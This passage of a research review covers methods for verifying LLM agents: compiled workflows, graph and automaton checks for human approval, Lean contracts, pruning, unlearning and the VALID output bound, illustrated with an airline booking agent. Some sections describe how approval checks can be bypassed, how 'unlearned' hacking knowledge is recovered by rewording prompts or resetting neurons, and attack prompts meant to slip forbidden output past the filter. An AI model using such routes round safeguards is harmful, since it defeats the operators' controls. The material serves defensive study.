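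The finished code must then pass four stages:

1. **Security:** static analysers search the code for known weaknesses, such as user text that could run as a database command.
2. **Syntax:** a parser, a type checker and a style checker read the code without running it.
3. **Execution:** the system runs the code on test inputs in an isolated environment.
4. **Accuracy:** the system compares the outputs with a set of known correct answers.

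If the code fails a stage, the model receives the errors and tries again, so the "one-time" model call can become several. Once the code is in use, it alone determines which step comes next. A step that has to interpret free text may still call a model, but the developer fixes the prompt, the trigger and the format of the answer in advance.

This looks like the first Futamura projection, with the job description as the program to compile. But code written by a model, unlike a specialiser's output, isn't guaranteed to agree with the original on every input, so the four stages have to make up for the missing guarantee.

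In a compiled booking agent, the basic-economy rule would be an `if` statement before the flight-change call. To cancel a booking, the program would look it up, apply the airline's rules, send the customer the details and wait for a reply. It would then use a model to check whether the reply confirms this cancellation, accept only "true" or "false" as output, and cancel the booking only if the output is "true".

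### Two experiments

Trooskens and colleagues tested the system on 400 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, each of which requires turning an English request into a call to the right function with the right arguments. They compared it with calling Claude Opus 4.5 for every request.

Compiling used 9,600 tokens once and none afterwards, while the direct method used 552 tokens per request. The totals are equal after about 17 requests (9,600 / 552), and after 1,000 requests the direct method has used 57 times as many tokens. For a million requests a month, compiling cut the estimated bill from $22,000 to $555. It also cut the median response time from 2 seconds to 4.5 milliseconds. These savings come from not calling the model, so a program that gave wrong answers would achieve them too.

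The system completed 384 of the 400 tasks correctly, or 96%. The other 16 programs failed the accuracy stage before deployment. Trooskens and colleagues also report 100% reliability after deployment, but that figure comes from a simulated comparison and counts only programs that had already matched the known answers.

The second experiment used 5,680 invoices from hundreds of vendors, many of them badly scanned. Here a program without a model did poorly.

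| Method | Key fields correct | Line items correct | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns, no model | 20.3% | 59.7% | 0.6 ms |
| Compiled code that calls a model to read fields | 80.0% | 80.4% | 2.7 s |
| Direct model call | 80.0% | 74.5% | 6.3 s |

Text patterns found only about one in ten customer names and currency amounts. The compiled version matched the direct call on key fields because it still used a model to read them, but it got one field in five wrong. Its run time was also less predictable than the median suggests, because about 10% of runs needed retries, which raised the mean to 10.3 seconds and the longest to 183 seconds. Fixing the order of the steps made the program's control flow deterministic, but the model's reading within a step remained as uncertain as before.

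### Passing tests is not proof

The accuracy stage checks only the cases in its test set, and the security stage misses some vulnerable programs. When Trooskens and colleagues tested the security stage on 20 deliberately vulnerable programs and 20 harmless ones, it flagged 15 of the vulnerable programs and none of the harmless ones.

An example in the paper's appendix shows what tests can miss. An insurer approves a drug if the patient has type 2 diabetes, or if the patient has a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30 and an earlier treatment has failed. A model extracts these facts from the doctor's notes, and ordinary code makes the decision. The job description requires the extracted BMI to be between 10 and 100, but the printed program doesn't check this. It checks the range of a blood-sugar reading instead, which plays no part in the decision. Suppose the model misreads a BMI of 29.0 as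 290 for a patient whose earlier treatment failed. Unless the extraction step checks the BMI range, the program will approve the drug. A test set without such a misreading would not reveal the problem.

A verifier could easily find it, because the decision has only a few branches and a solver can search for any input that leads to approval with a BMI above 100. Compiling makes this sort of proof feasible, but someone still has to do it, and Trooskens and colleagues list formal verification of the generated code as future work.

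For the compiled booking agent, a proof of the basic-economy property would need only the program and a correct description of the tools. The confirmation property can be proved only in part. A verifier can prove that the cancellation call runs only after the program has sent the details of that booking and the model has returned "true". But that answer is correct only if the model understood the customer's English, and checking its form does not help because "true" has the right form whether or not the customer agreed.

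### Workflows as graphs

Many developers still use the model for most steps and fix only the workflow, meaning the steps and the permitted moves between them. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts the workflow from code written in one of four agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK) and checks it before anything runs.

The tool represents a workflow as a directed graph G = (V, E, κ_V, κ_E, T, v₀, V_f). V is a finite set of nodes, one for each step, and E is the set of edges, the permitted moves. The labels κ_V give each node a kind, such as model call, tool call, human or router (a node that chooses between branches). The labels κ_E do the same for edges, which may be direct, conditional, parallel or part of a loop. T lists the tools that each tool node can call, v₀ is the entry and V_f the set of exits. Agentproof runs six checks:

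1. Every exit is reachable from the entry.
2. Every node that is reachable from the entry can reach some exit.
3. Every node except an exit has an outgoing edge.
4. Every edge that leaves a router is conditional.
5. The graph contains a human node.
6. Every tool node names at least one tool.

Requiring a human node somewhere in the graph is a weak condition, because the workflow may never pass through it. Agentproof therefore offers an optional coverage check. The developer names sensitive tools, and every path from the entry to any of them must pass through a human node.

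### Searching for an unapproved cancellation

Suppose the airline wants a member of staff to approve every cancellation. Its workflow has eight nodes:

- start → classify request → route
- route → look up booking → human approval → cancel → end
- route → change flight → end

A developer later adds an edge from "change flight" to "cancel", for customers who find no other flight that suits them. The graph still contains a human node, so all six checks pass.

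The coverage check deletes "human approval" and its edges, then searches from the start. The search reaches "classify request" and "route", then "look up booking" and "change flight". "Look up booking" now leads nowhere, but "change flight" leads to "cancel", so the check fails. Agentproof reports the path from the start through "classify request", "route" and "change flight" to "cancel". If the developer redirects the new edge to "human approval", a repeated search reaches every remaining node except "cancel".

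That result proves that every path to "cancel" in the graph goes through approval, because any path that avoided approval would have remained after the deletion and the search would have found it. The proof holds whatever the customer writes and however the model classifies the request, because the search follows every branch. The search is also fast, since its running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes and edges.

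The coverage check can still miss unapproved cancellations. If the developer adds an edge from "cancel" back to itself so that a customer can cancel several bookings, every path to "cancel" still passes through "human approval" at least once. The check therefore succeeds, although staff approve only the first cancellation. The formal confirmation rule that accepted a "yes" from anywhere in the conversation had the same defect.

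### Combining the graph with an automaton

To catch the second cancellation, the checker has to remember what has happened since the first. Agentproof does this with a finite automaton, a machine that has a few states and moves between them as events occur. One of its rule forms, written a → F b, requires that after event a, event b must occur before a occurs again. With a as cancellation and b as approval, the automaton has three states:

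- **Idle:** a cancellation moves it to "waiting".
- **Waiting:** an approval moves it back to "idle", and another cancellation moves it to "violated".
- **Violated:** it stays there.

Agentproof then searches the product of the graph and the automaton, which consists of pairs (node, state). It starts at (start, idle), follows the edges of the graph and updates the state at each node. With eight nodes and three states, there are at most 24 pairs, however long the conversation. The first cancellation moves the automaton to "waiting". The edge from "cancel" to itself then leads to a second cancellation, which moves the automaton to "violated", and Agentproof reports the path. If the developer sends the loop through "human approval" instead, no path reaches "violated".

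The airline needs both checks. The coverage check shows that an approval comes before the first cancellation, and the automaton shows that there is another approval between each cancellation and the next. The automaton alone would accept a single cancellation that nobody approved.

This matters for the paper's rule on approving software deployments, which has the form deploy → F approve. By the paper's definition, a team that deploys first and seeks approval afterwards complies, though the rule is presumably meant to require approval first. The rule language has no operators that refer to the past, so "approve before deploying" has no direct translation. Xavier and colleagues report that all 15 of their policies fit the language, but acknowledge that the same team wrote the policies and designed the language.

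### What the tool found, and what it cannot see

Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes, which they wrote themselves and seeded with typical mistakes. Five had structural defects, including an email assistant that drafted replies to normal-priority messages but had no edge to the step that sends them. Ten had no human node, although Xavier and colleagues thought human oversight was arguably unnecessary for some of those. They point out that these figures measure whether the tool can detect defects and are weak evidence of how common defects are in practice. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on artificial graphs with 5,000 nodes.

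The guarantee depends on the extracted graph matching the real workflow. For LangGraph, the tool identifies human steps by the word "human" in the node's name. If the airline's developer had called the node "staff approval", the tool would have treated it as a model call and raised a false alarm. More seriously, the tool could count a model step called "summarise for human" as an approval. The extraction tests used 27 small examples built for the purpose, and the results may not carry over to the variety of real code. Some frameworks also let a workflow change while it runs, in which case the earlier result no longer applies.

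Even a correct graph can produce false alarms, because the product search follows branches that the routing conditions would never allow. The paper does not measure how often this happens.

The check also has a more basic limit, because the graph's definition attaches tools only to tool nodes. If a developer lets one model node call any of the fourteen booking tools in a loop until it is finished, the graph has no separate "cancel" node to search for. The check helps the airline only if "cancel" is a separate step that the model cannot call from anywhere else.

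### Assuming that every step works

Graph checks ignore what happens inside a step. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tries to include it using Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. From each step's English instructions, a language model writes a precondition, which must hold before the step starts, and a postcondition, which should hold when it finishes. Lean then checks that earlier steps always establish what a later step needs.

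This finds real mistakes. In one workflow for fixing software bugs, the step that verified a fix needed evidence from an earlier step, but each step ran without the conversation history, so it never received that evidence. After the repair, GPT-5.2's success rate on 50 hard programming tasks rose from 52% to 62%.

The proofs assume that if a step's precondition holds, the model can produce a result that satisfies the postcondition. Wang and colleagues call this assumption LLMExec. Suppose a step in the airline's workflow is "obtain consent", with the postcondition "the customer has agreed to cancel this booking", and the cancellation step has that same statement as its precondition. Lean accepts the workflow at once, but the proof assumes that the model can judge consent correctly, which is the hard part of the confirmation property.

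The word "can" weakens the result further, because it means the assumption is only that at least one of the model's possible results is good. Chaining the steps therefore shows that a successful run is possible, whereas a safety property has to hold on every run. A stronger and more useful assumption would be that each step meets its postcondition at least 99% of the time when its precondition holds. A run of ten steps would then succeed at least 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% of the time. Someone would have to measure the 99% under conditions that match the deployment.

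Such a proof still narrows the search for faults. If the workflow is consistent but a run breaks one of the stated conditions, some step must have failed to meet its postcondition. Wang and colleagues use this to examine completed runs. Of the 1,460 conditions in their 12 test workflows, ordinary code can check 1,302, and the other 158 need a language model as judge. A manual review found that the annotating model had got 36 conditions wrong, mostly by making them too permissive, but correcting them did not change whether any workflow passed.

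Workflows that passed the check also performed better. Across five models, they solved 58% of the programming tasks, compared with 43% for workflows that failed it. On 100 questions about AI papers, the figures were 37% and 28%. Each average covers only three workflows. A consistent plan is a sign of quality, but it does not establish that the agent will do the job correctly, since even the verified workflows failed on about four programming tasks in ten.

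### Does the workflow match the written procedure?

A workflow can pass all of these checks and still leave out a rule from the written policy. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a compiler called ARTIC, which uses a model to turn a procedure written in English into steps that declare which "artifacts" they read and write. An artifact is a named intermediate result, such as a risk score or a medical record.

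ARTIC checks the compiled workflow against the source in three ways. First, ordinary code checks that every artifact a step reads is available on every path to that step. If the airline's workflow fetched the membership tier only for customers who ask about baggage, but a later step used the tier for everyone, the workflow would fail this check. A model then compares the two versions piece by piece, on the principle that small comparisons are easier than large ones. Finally, ARTIC generates test cases, including pairs in which changing one condition should change the outcome, and a model simulates the source and the compiled workflow separately on each case. In one medical example, the source required a referral from a qualifying person, but the compiled workflow checked only that a referral existed. The two simulations diverged on a case with a referral from somebody else.

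The paper argues formally that if the pieces of two workflows match, the whole workflows match. But it defines a match by whether a model behaves the same way when it simulates both. If the model misreads "or" as "and" in both versions, the simulations agree and the error remains. A "compiled" workflow with a single step that hands the entire original text to a model also counts as a perfect match. The argument is a good way to organise the testing, but it doesn't prove that the compiled workflow does what the procedure's author meant.

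On 488 cases from 11 fields, compiling raised three models' average success rates from 62% to 85%, 46% to 82% and 60% to 85%. In the medical field, leaving out the simulations lowered the success rate from 88% to 80%, and leaving out the piece-by-piece comparison as well lowered it to 72%. That field had only 25 cases, so each drop amounts to two cases. On warehouse inspections, however, one model fell from 80% with the plain text to 50% with the compiled workflow. Xu and colleagues attribute low scores in that field to steps that need judgement, but this does not explain why the same model did better without compilation.

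*Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) starts from rules that are already machine-readable, which makes a proof possible. The rules are trees of conditions joined by "and" and "or", taken from a benchmark of procedures for banks, hotels and other services. A compiler that uses no model turns each tree into a program, and produces all 830 programs in about a tenth of a second. The proof works upwards from the leaves, each of which compares the result of one check with the value that the rule requires. An "and" succeeds if all its parts do, and an "or" succeeds if at least one does. The program therefore reaches the requested action exactly when the rules permit it.

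The proof assumes that whoever runs the program follows it and reports each check truthfully. Here a language model runs the program by reading it as text, and the surrounding software records departures from the program but does not block them. A separate test of the 830 programs confirmed only that they were well formed, for example that every function they call exists.

Results on 125 banking tasks show how much the assumption matters. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 70% with the rules in ordinary prose, 86% with the compiled program in its prompt, and 93% when the software showed it one function at a time. It also refused all 86 requests that it should have refused. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, fell from 75% with the whole program to 49% with one function at a time. The same proof covered the programs in both cases, but it does not apply when a model fails to follow them. Yu and colleagues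 therefore recommend building hard limits on irreversible actions into the tools themselves.

An airline whose written policy is in English would first have to translate it into such a tree, a step Yu and colleagues did not test. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, identifies translation as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, GPT-4o translated planning problems into a formal language with valid syntax 96% of the time, but only 25% of its translations had the right meaning. Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, may well do better. Even so, software can check only that a rule is well formed, so someone who knows the airline's policy has to read the tree to check that its rules are the right ones.

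### Which tasks fit

Dantas and colleagues object that static checks work only for finite workflows specified in advance, while most deployed agents plan as they go. "Finite" here means that the number of nodes is limited. A small graph with a loop still covers conversations of any length, as the 24 pairs in the airline example do.

The main restriction is that the developer must specify the workflow in advance. Programming and research agents decide what to do next based on what they have just found in the code or in their sources. A developer could represent either agent as a single model node that loops with all its tools, but checking that graph would establish almost nothing. One partial remedy is to have the agent write its plan as a graph and to check each new plan before it runs. The checks are fast enough for this, but they would cover only the steps and tools that the plan makes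 explicit. Another partial remedy is to leave the order of steps open and check the rules at each tool call.

Trooskens and colleagues suggest a sensible way to divide jobs between compiled code and agents. Fully compiled code suits jobs in which every step has structured input and a definite answer. Compiled code with limited model calls suits jobs whose steps are known but involve reading free text. Agents that plan for themselves suit jobs whose steps nobody can list beforehand.

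The airline's work is one of the jobs that mix known steps and free text. The written policy already lists what the agent may do, and the workflow can hand every other request to a member of staff. Handing over a request changes no booking, so it cannot break either property, but more customers have to wait for a person. To draw the graph, the airline also has to settle some of the loopholes in its policy, such as whether a customer can upgrade a basic-economy booking and then change its flight.

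At least two model calls would remain in this workflow, one to classify the request and one to judge whether the customer has agreed. A wrong classification may waste the customer's time, but it cannot make the workflow take a path outside the graph. If the second call wrongly finds that the customer has agreed, the workflow cancels a booking that the customer wanted to keep.

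## Narrowing the model: pruning, distillation and bounds on its output

The model calls that remain in the booking workflow go to a general language model, so a proof about them has to account for all of its weights. An airline could try to reduce the model to only the parts that handle bookings. The smaller network would be easier to analyse and could not misuse the skills that had been removed. Both benefits depend on whether an engineer can separate one skill in a network from the others.

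### Ways to make a network smaller

A neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons, each of which combines its inputs using adjustable numbers, the weights. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's predictions are from the right answers. Pruning deletes neurons from a network that has already finished training. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, choose the neurons by an ablation score. For each neuron g, they switch g off and measure how much the average loss changes on examples of the narrow task:

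s(g) = |average loss with g − average loss without g|

Suppose the loss on booking conversations is 0.20. If switching off one neuron raises it to 0.21 and switching off another raises it to 0.90, their scores are 0.01 and 0.70. The pruner deletes neurons in order, starting with the lowest score, until the network is small enough. Each score measures the effect of removing one neuron alone, so two neurons that can compensate for each other may both score low, even though deleting both would raise the loss sharply.

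Large networks have too many neurons to switch off one at a time and measure how the loss changes. An attribution score estimates that change for each neuron from the slope of the loss with respect to the neuron's weights. It multiplies each slope by the change that would bring the weight to zero, then adds the results. The slopes for all neurons can be computed together, but the estimate is exact only if the loss changes linearly as the weights go to zero.

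A network is easier to prune if its unneeded neurons already have weights near zero. Group lasso training encourages this by adding a penalty to the loss:

λ · Σ √(sum of the squared weights of g), summed over all neurons g

A neuron with weights 3 and 4 adds λ√(3² + 4²) = 5λ to the penalty. Because of the square root, shortening a neuron's weight vector by a given amount reduces the penalty equally however small the weights already are, so the weights of a neuron that contributes little to the task go all the way to zero. With plain squares, the reduction would get smaller as the weights shrank, and many neurons would stay slightly active.

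Distillation trains a new, smaller network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. Suppose that after the words "your flight is", the teacher gives "confirmed" a probability of 70% and "delayed" 20%. The student learns both probabilities, whereas ordinary training text shows only the word that came next.

A partial evaluator preserves behaviour on every input, but none of these methods does. They keep the average loss low on sample data, which makes them closer to the debloating tools that keep whatever code ran on a set of sample inputs. Nothing known about the large model can therefore be assumed to hold for the small one. This is acceptable if the verifier checks the small network directly, because that is the network the airline deploys.

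### Broad training for a narrow skill

Training on narrow data from the start is the simplest way to get a narrow model, but it can fail, and Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to show how. Each input is a string of bits, four of which are control bits. Each control bit stands for the simple task of reporting whether the number of ones among four particular bits elsewhere in the string is odd or even. When all four control bits are on, the network must report whether the number of ones among all 16 of those bits is odd or even.

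When the training data mixed the four simple tasks with the composite one in equal parts, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within two billion examples, most of them within 200 million. When the data contained only the composite task, none of the 40 networks learned it within two billion examples.

Odd-or-even problems are hard to learn because flipping any one bit reverses the answer. A network that uses only 15 of the 16 relevant bits does no better than chance, so its accuracy gives no sign of partial progress. The simple tasks provide intermediate steps. A network can learn four small answers in its first layer and combine them in its second, which is again a problem with only four inputs. Consistent with this explanation, networks with one hidden layer learned more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded on the mixed data.

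Michaud and colleagues describe the task as fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad body of text. It isn't clear whether booking conversations resemble the artificial task in needing broad training. Judging whether "fine, but only if I get the money back" agrees to a cancellation seems to require a good deal of general English, and an airline's transcripts may be a poor place to learn it. If so, the practical route is to start from a general model and cut it down.

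### Skills that survive pruning

Narrowing a model by pruning would be easy if each skill had its own neurons. To test whether this is so, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of parity (odd-or-even) tasks, each with three simple tasks and their combination. They then pruned the networks to keep one combination and remove the other.

The networks' accuracy fell quickly as neurons were pruned, but 1,000 further training steps restored it. That is too few steps to learn the task from scratch, so some of the original mechanism must have survived. The combination that pruning was meant to remove often survived in the same way. Even after the harshest pruning that the wanted skill could survive, a little training brought back part of the unwanted one. How much came back depended on the random starting weights, and in some networks the unwanted skill disappeared permanently.

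Group lasso training worked better. Michaud and colleagues trained the networks with the penalty for 10,000 steps on the wanted combination alone, then pruned them. The networks could lose more neurons before the wanted skill suffered, and further training did not restore the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. The penalty had removed the circuitry that the wanted task did not use, whereas an ablation score only estimates where that circuitry is.

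A second comparison used pictures of handwritten digits, with the even digits as the narrow task and 97% accuracy as the target for every method. Pruning with either group lasso or attribution scores needed fewer examples for a given network size than distillation or training from scratch. Below 25 hidden neurons, only aggressive pruning reached the target consistently. Exact proof methods can handle a network that small, though it only has to recognise five digits.

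### A language model cut down to Python

Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model from Meta, with the prediction of Python code as the narrow task. Deleting the neurons with the lowest attribution scores raised the loss quickly, but further training on Python recovered the performance. At a given size and amount of training data, the pruned models predicted Python better than new networks trained from scratch or distilled from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. Michaud and colleagues call this finding tentative because they did not tune the settings for each network size. The comparison also favours the pruned models because it does not count the text Meta used to train the original, though this is fair for an airline that can download such a model for free.

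After moderate further training, models that had lost random neurons did as well as those that had lost the lowest-scoring ones, which is another reason to doubt that the method specialises the model. If Llama had one set of neurons for Python and another for everything else, removing the lowest-scoring neurons should have worked better. Michaud and colleagues concede that a more sophisticated way of choosing neurons might do so. They also tested the pruned models only on Python. The experiment therefore provides a way to make a smaller Python model with little compute, but no evidence about whether that model has lost other abilities, such as writing poems.

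The reduction in size is modest for the purposes of verification. Llama-3.2-1B has about 131,000 neurons of the kind Michaud and colleagues pruned. Deleting 80% of them, the highest share in one of their experiments, leaves about 26,000, plus the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

### Cleaner neurons than expected

Michaud and colleagues explain their results with the view, standard in 2025, that a single neuron often mixes unrelated concepts and a single concept is spread over many neurons. Several studies from late 2026 challenge the claim that neurons often mix unrelated concepts. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B have one main job and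 another 7% have two related ones. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as a single job.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on one grammar task.

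These findings should help an engineer who wants to know what a neuron does before deleting it, but they do not mean that a deployment has neurons used only for it. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron has one clear function, but deleting it to remove knowledge of hacking tools would also damage knowledge of the Bible. A booking agent presumably needs it for passengers called John. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so the second half of the older view still holds.

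A network can use few of its neurons on each token and still need many of them across a deployment, which limits how much pruning can remove. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a model in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts. Within the chosen experts, they kept the most strongly activated 7.8% of neurons and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by only 2.9%. But they selected these neurons afresh for each token, whereas pruning has to fix one set in advance for every conversation. If each token used a random 7.8% of the neurons, 30 tokens would together use 1 − 0.922³⁰, or about 91%. The true figure would be lower because real tokens have more neurons in common than random selection would give, especially in booking conversations. An airline would need to measure the total across all its conversations.

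The number of neurons needed for each token also grows with the model, so a verifier has more to examine in a larger model even though it uses a smaller share of its neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports the same measurement for 23 open models, again allowing a 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest to the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

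A proof would need a complete account of the remaining neurons, including the few that nobody understands yet, and that seems some way off. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-standing aim of fully decomposing networks to work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

### Do removed skills stay removed?

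Unlearning trains a model to do badly on unwanted material, with the aim of removing a skill or some knowledge without making the network smaller. Developers use it to target dangerous knowledge, and an airline might use it to make a model forget everything except travel. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that most of the unlearning methods it tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

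Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had undergone unlearning of cybersecurity knowledge, using 1,987 multiple-choice questions. A report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the main figures. Some models scored close to 25% when they had to choose A, B, C or D, which is what guessing would achieve. Shone and Dunlap then left out the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. Of the 23 models, 14 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

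The knowledge was hidden in different ways. In some models, text about cybersecurity triggered a disturbance that disrupted the rest of the computation. In others, the answer formed in the middle layers and the last layers suppressed it. For several models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state restored some of the suppressed answers to first place. 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) also describes a 2024 experiment in which Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the deleted facts. Accuracy on other deleted facts, which nobody could have inferred from the first group, returned to 88% of its original level.

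A customer of the airline cannot reset neurons or retrain the model, so recovery through prompts matters more here. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study in which standard tests suggested that a model had forgotten something, but reworded questions and strategic prompts brought it out. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports recovery in up to 84.3% of tests. The typical rate may be much lower, but an attacker can use whichever method works best.

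The best evidence for lasting removal is still the group lasso result, which comes from networks with two hidden layers trained on an artificial task. An airline that prunes a language model should therefore assume that unwanted skills remain until serious attempts to bring them back have failed. The airline also has to keep the skill behind its two properties, so even a model that knows only about bookings can still cancel the wrong one.

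### Comparing two models' probabilities

Instead of removing skills, an operator can leave the general model intact and limit what comes out of it. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, present a method called VALID that does this with a proven bound. It uses a capable general model L and a small guide model G, trained from scratch only on text from the intended domain. L(y | x) is the probability that L answers prompt x with reply y, and G(y) is the probability that G produces y with no prompt at all. The designer chooses a threshold k and a maximum number of attempts T. A request then goes through these steps:

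1. L receives the prompt x and proposes a reply y, which is N tokens long.
2. The system computes L(y | x) and G(y).
3. If log₂(L(y | x) / G(y)) ≤ kN, the system releases y.
4. Otherwise L proposes another reply. After T rejections, the system declines to answer.

The threshold grows with N because a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose L gives each token of a reply probability 0.1. If the reply is in the domain and G gives each token 0.05, the ratio doubles with every token, so its base-2 logarithm grows by 1 per token. If the reply is outside the domain and G gives each token only 0.01, the logarithm grows by 3.3 per token. With k = 2, the system accepts the first reply and rejects the second at any length. A fixed threshold would reject even in-domain replies once they were long enough.

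### Proof of the bound

Let M(y | x) be the probability that the whole system answers x with y. Emde and colleagues prove that, for every prompt x,

M(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ · T · G(y).

For a given x and y, the test in step 3 always has the same outcome. If it rejects y, M(y | x) = 0 and the bound holds. If it accepts y, rearranging the test gives L(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ · G(y). In each of the T rounds, the system releases y with probability at most L(y | x), the probability that L proposes y if that round is reached. Summing over the rounds gives M(y | x) ≤ T · L(y | x) ≤ T · 2ᵏᴺ · G(y).

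The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so the bound covers every possible attack. For a reply of 20 tokens, with k = 2, T = 1 and a probability of 0.01 per token under G, G(y) = 0.01²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰ and 2ᵏᴺ = 2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹². The system therefore produces this reply with probability at most about 10⁻²⁸. If G gives each token a probability of 0.3 instead, the bound is (4 × 0.3)²⁰ ≈ 38. This is above 1, so it does not restrict the reply, which is the right outcome for a reply in the domain. With k = 2, the bound becomes useful when the geometric mean of G's per-token probabilities falls below 1/4.

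The filter defeats the attacker because it penalises replies that are likely under L. A prompt such as "Repeat after me", followed by the forbidden text, makes L almost certain to propose that text, so the ratio is very high and the system rejects it. The text can pass the filter only under prompts for which L rarely proposes it.

The bound remains true if G is badly trained, but it is then useless. The operator needs the probability that L actually used for each token, so a vendor's service that returns only text is not enough. The bound can also cover models that write hidden reasoning before they reply, as current models often do. If the system computes L's probability with the reasoning included in x, the inequality holds for every possible piece of reasoning and therefore also on average.

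### Test domains and refusals

Emde and colleagues tested VALID in three domains.

| Domain | General model L | Parameters in G | Examples of text outside the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2b | 33.7 million | Film reviews, an old Bible |
| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2b | 109.3 million | News on other subjects, film reviews |
| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million | Questions on non-medical subjects |

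When k was set so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of the texts that belonged to the domain, the bound was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of the texts outside it. This held in all three domains. A tighter bound means more wrong rejections, so a looser threshold works very well if the aim is only to tell the two kinds of text apart. In the medical domain, k = 5.35 rejected 99% of the texts outside the domain and only 1% of those inside.

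An operator would more likely choose the bound first and then measure how much performance is lost. For the medical system, a bound of 10⁻⁵ on every text in the out-of-domain test set meant rejecting 15% of the texts in the domain. Emde and colleagues also tested the system on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. They counted a question as correct only if L answered it correctly and the filter would accept the correct answer written out in full. The score was 73.4% without a filter, 66.7% with a bound of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with 10⁻¹⁰.

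Raising T reduces refusals and loosens the bound only slightly. If the filter rejects 10% of L's proposals for some prompt, three attempts lower the chance of no answer to 0.1³, or one in a thousand, while the bound only triples. This helps when another proposal for the same prompt might pass, but the booking agent could often face prompts for which every correct proposal fails, because the airline's written policy requires it to list the details of an action before asking for a "yes". A random booking code of six letters and digits, for example, has 36⁶ possible values. L copies the code from the conversation with near certainty, but G, which does not have the conversation, can only guess. The code alone adds about 31 to the logarithm of the ratio, and a reply of 20 tokens with k = 2 is allowed only 40 in total. Names, dates and prices add more. The airline could reduce the problem by replacing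 such details with fixed placeholders before the comparison, but would then need a separate check on the values.

### One forbidden reply, or all of them

The theorem bounds the probability of each reply separately. An operator usually wants a bound on the probability that the system gives any forbidden reply, which means adding up the bounds for all forbidden replies. Emde and colleagues call this sum intractable, because the number of forbidden replies grows exponentially with their length and nobody can describe the set precisely. They instead report the highest bound among the replies in a finite test set.

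The bound on all replies about a forbidden subject can be much weaker than the bound on each one. In the example with 20 tokens, each reply had a bound of 0.04²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸. Suppose the forbidden subject allows b reasonable choices for each token, so that there are b²⁰ such replies, all with the same bound. The total is then (0.04b)²⁰. For b = 10, this is about 10⁻⁸, which is still a very strong guarantee. For b = 25, it is 1, which guarantees nothing.

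Adding up the theorem's bounds for all forbidden replies of N tokens gives a bound on their total probability, equal to 2ᵏᴺ · T multiplied by the probability that G, running on its own, produces any of them. With k = 2, the multiplier is about 10¹² for 20 tokens and exceeds 10¹²⁰ for 200. Even for 20 tokens, keeping the total below one in a thousand would require the operator to show that G produces a forbidden reply less than once in 10¹⁵ attempts, a rate far too low to establish by sampling.

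One of the paper's examples shows how easily the two kinds of bound are confused. Emde and colleagues imagine a system that answers 10 requests a second and an operator who can accept one reply from a forbidden test set each year. They recommend a bound of about 10⁻⁹. The system answers about 3.2 × 10⁸ requests a year, so any particular forbidden reply would appear at most 0.3 times a year on average. If the set contains 1,000 replies, the bounds add up to about 300 forbidden replies a year. The true number may be far smaller, but the certificate does not establish that.

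An attacker can also try to exploit the number of possible replies, since each has its own bound. Emde and colleagues consider a prompt that tells L to begin with a strange string of characters and then give forbidden instructions, such as how to build a bomb, in the hope that the string will make G assign a higher probability to whatever follows. They think this is very unlikely to work, because G was never trained on text about building bombs and the attacker cannot see its probabilities.

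### On the subject and still wrong

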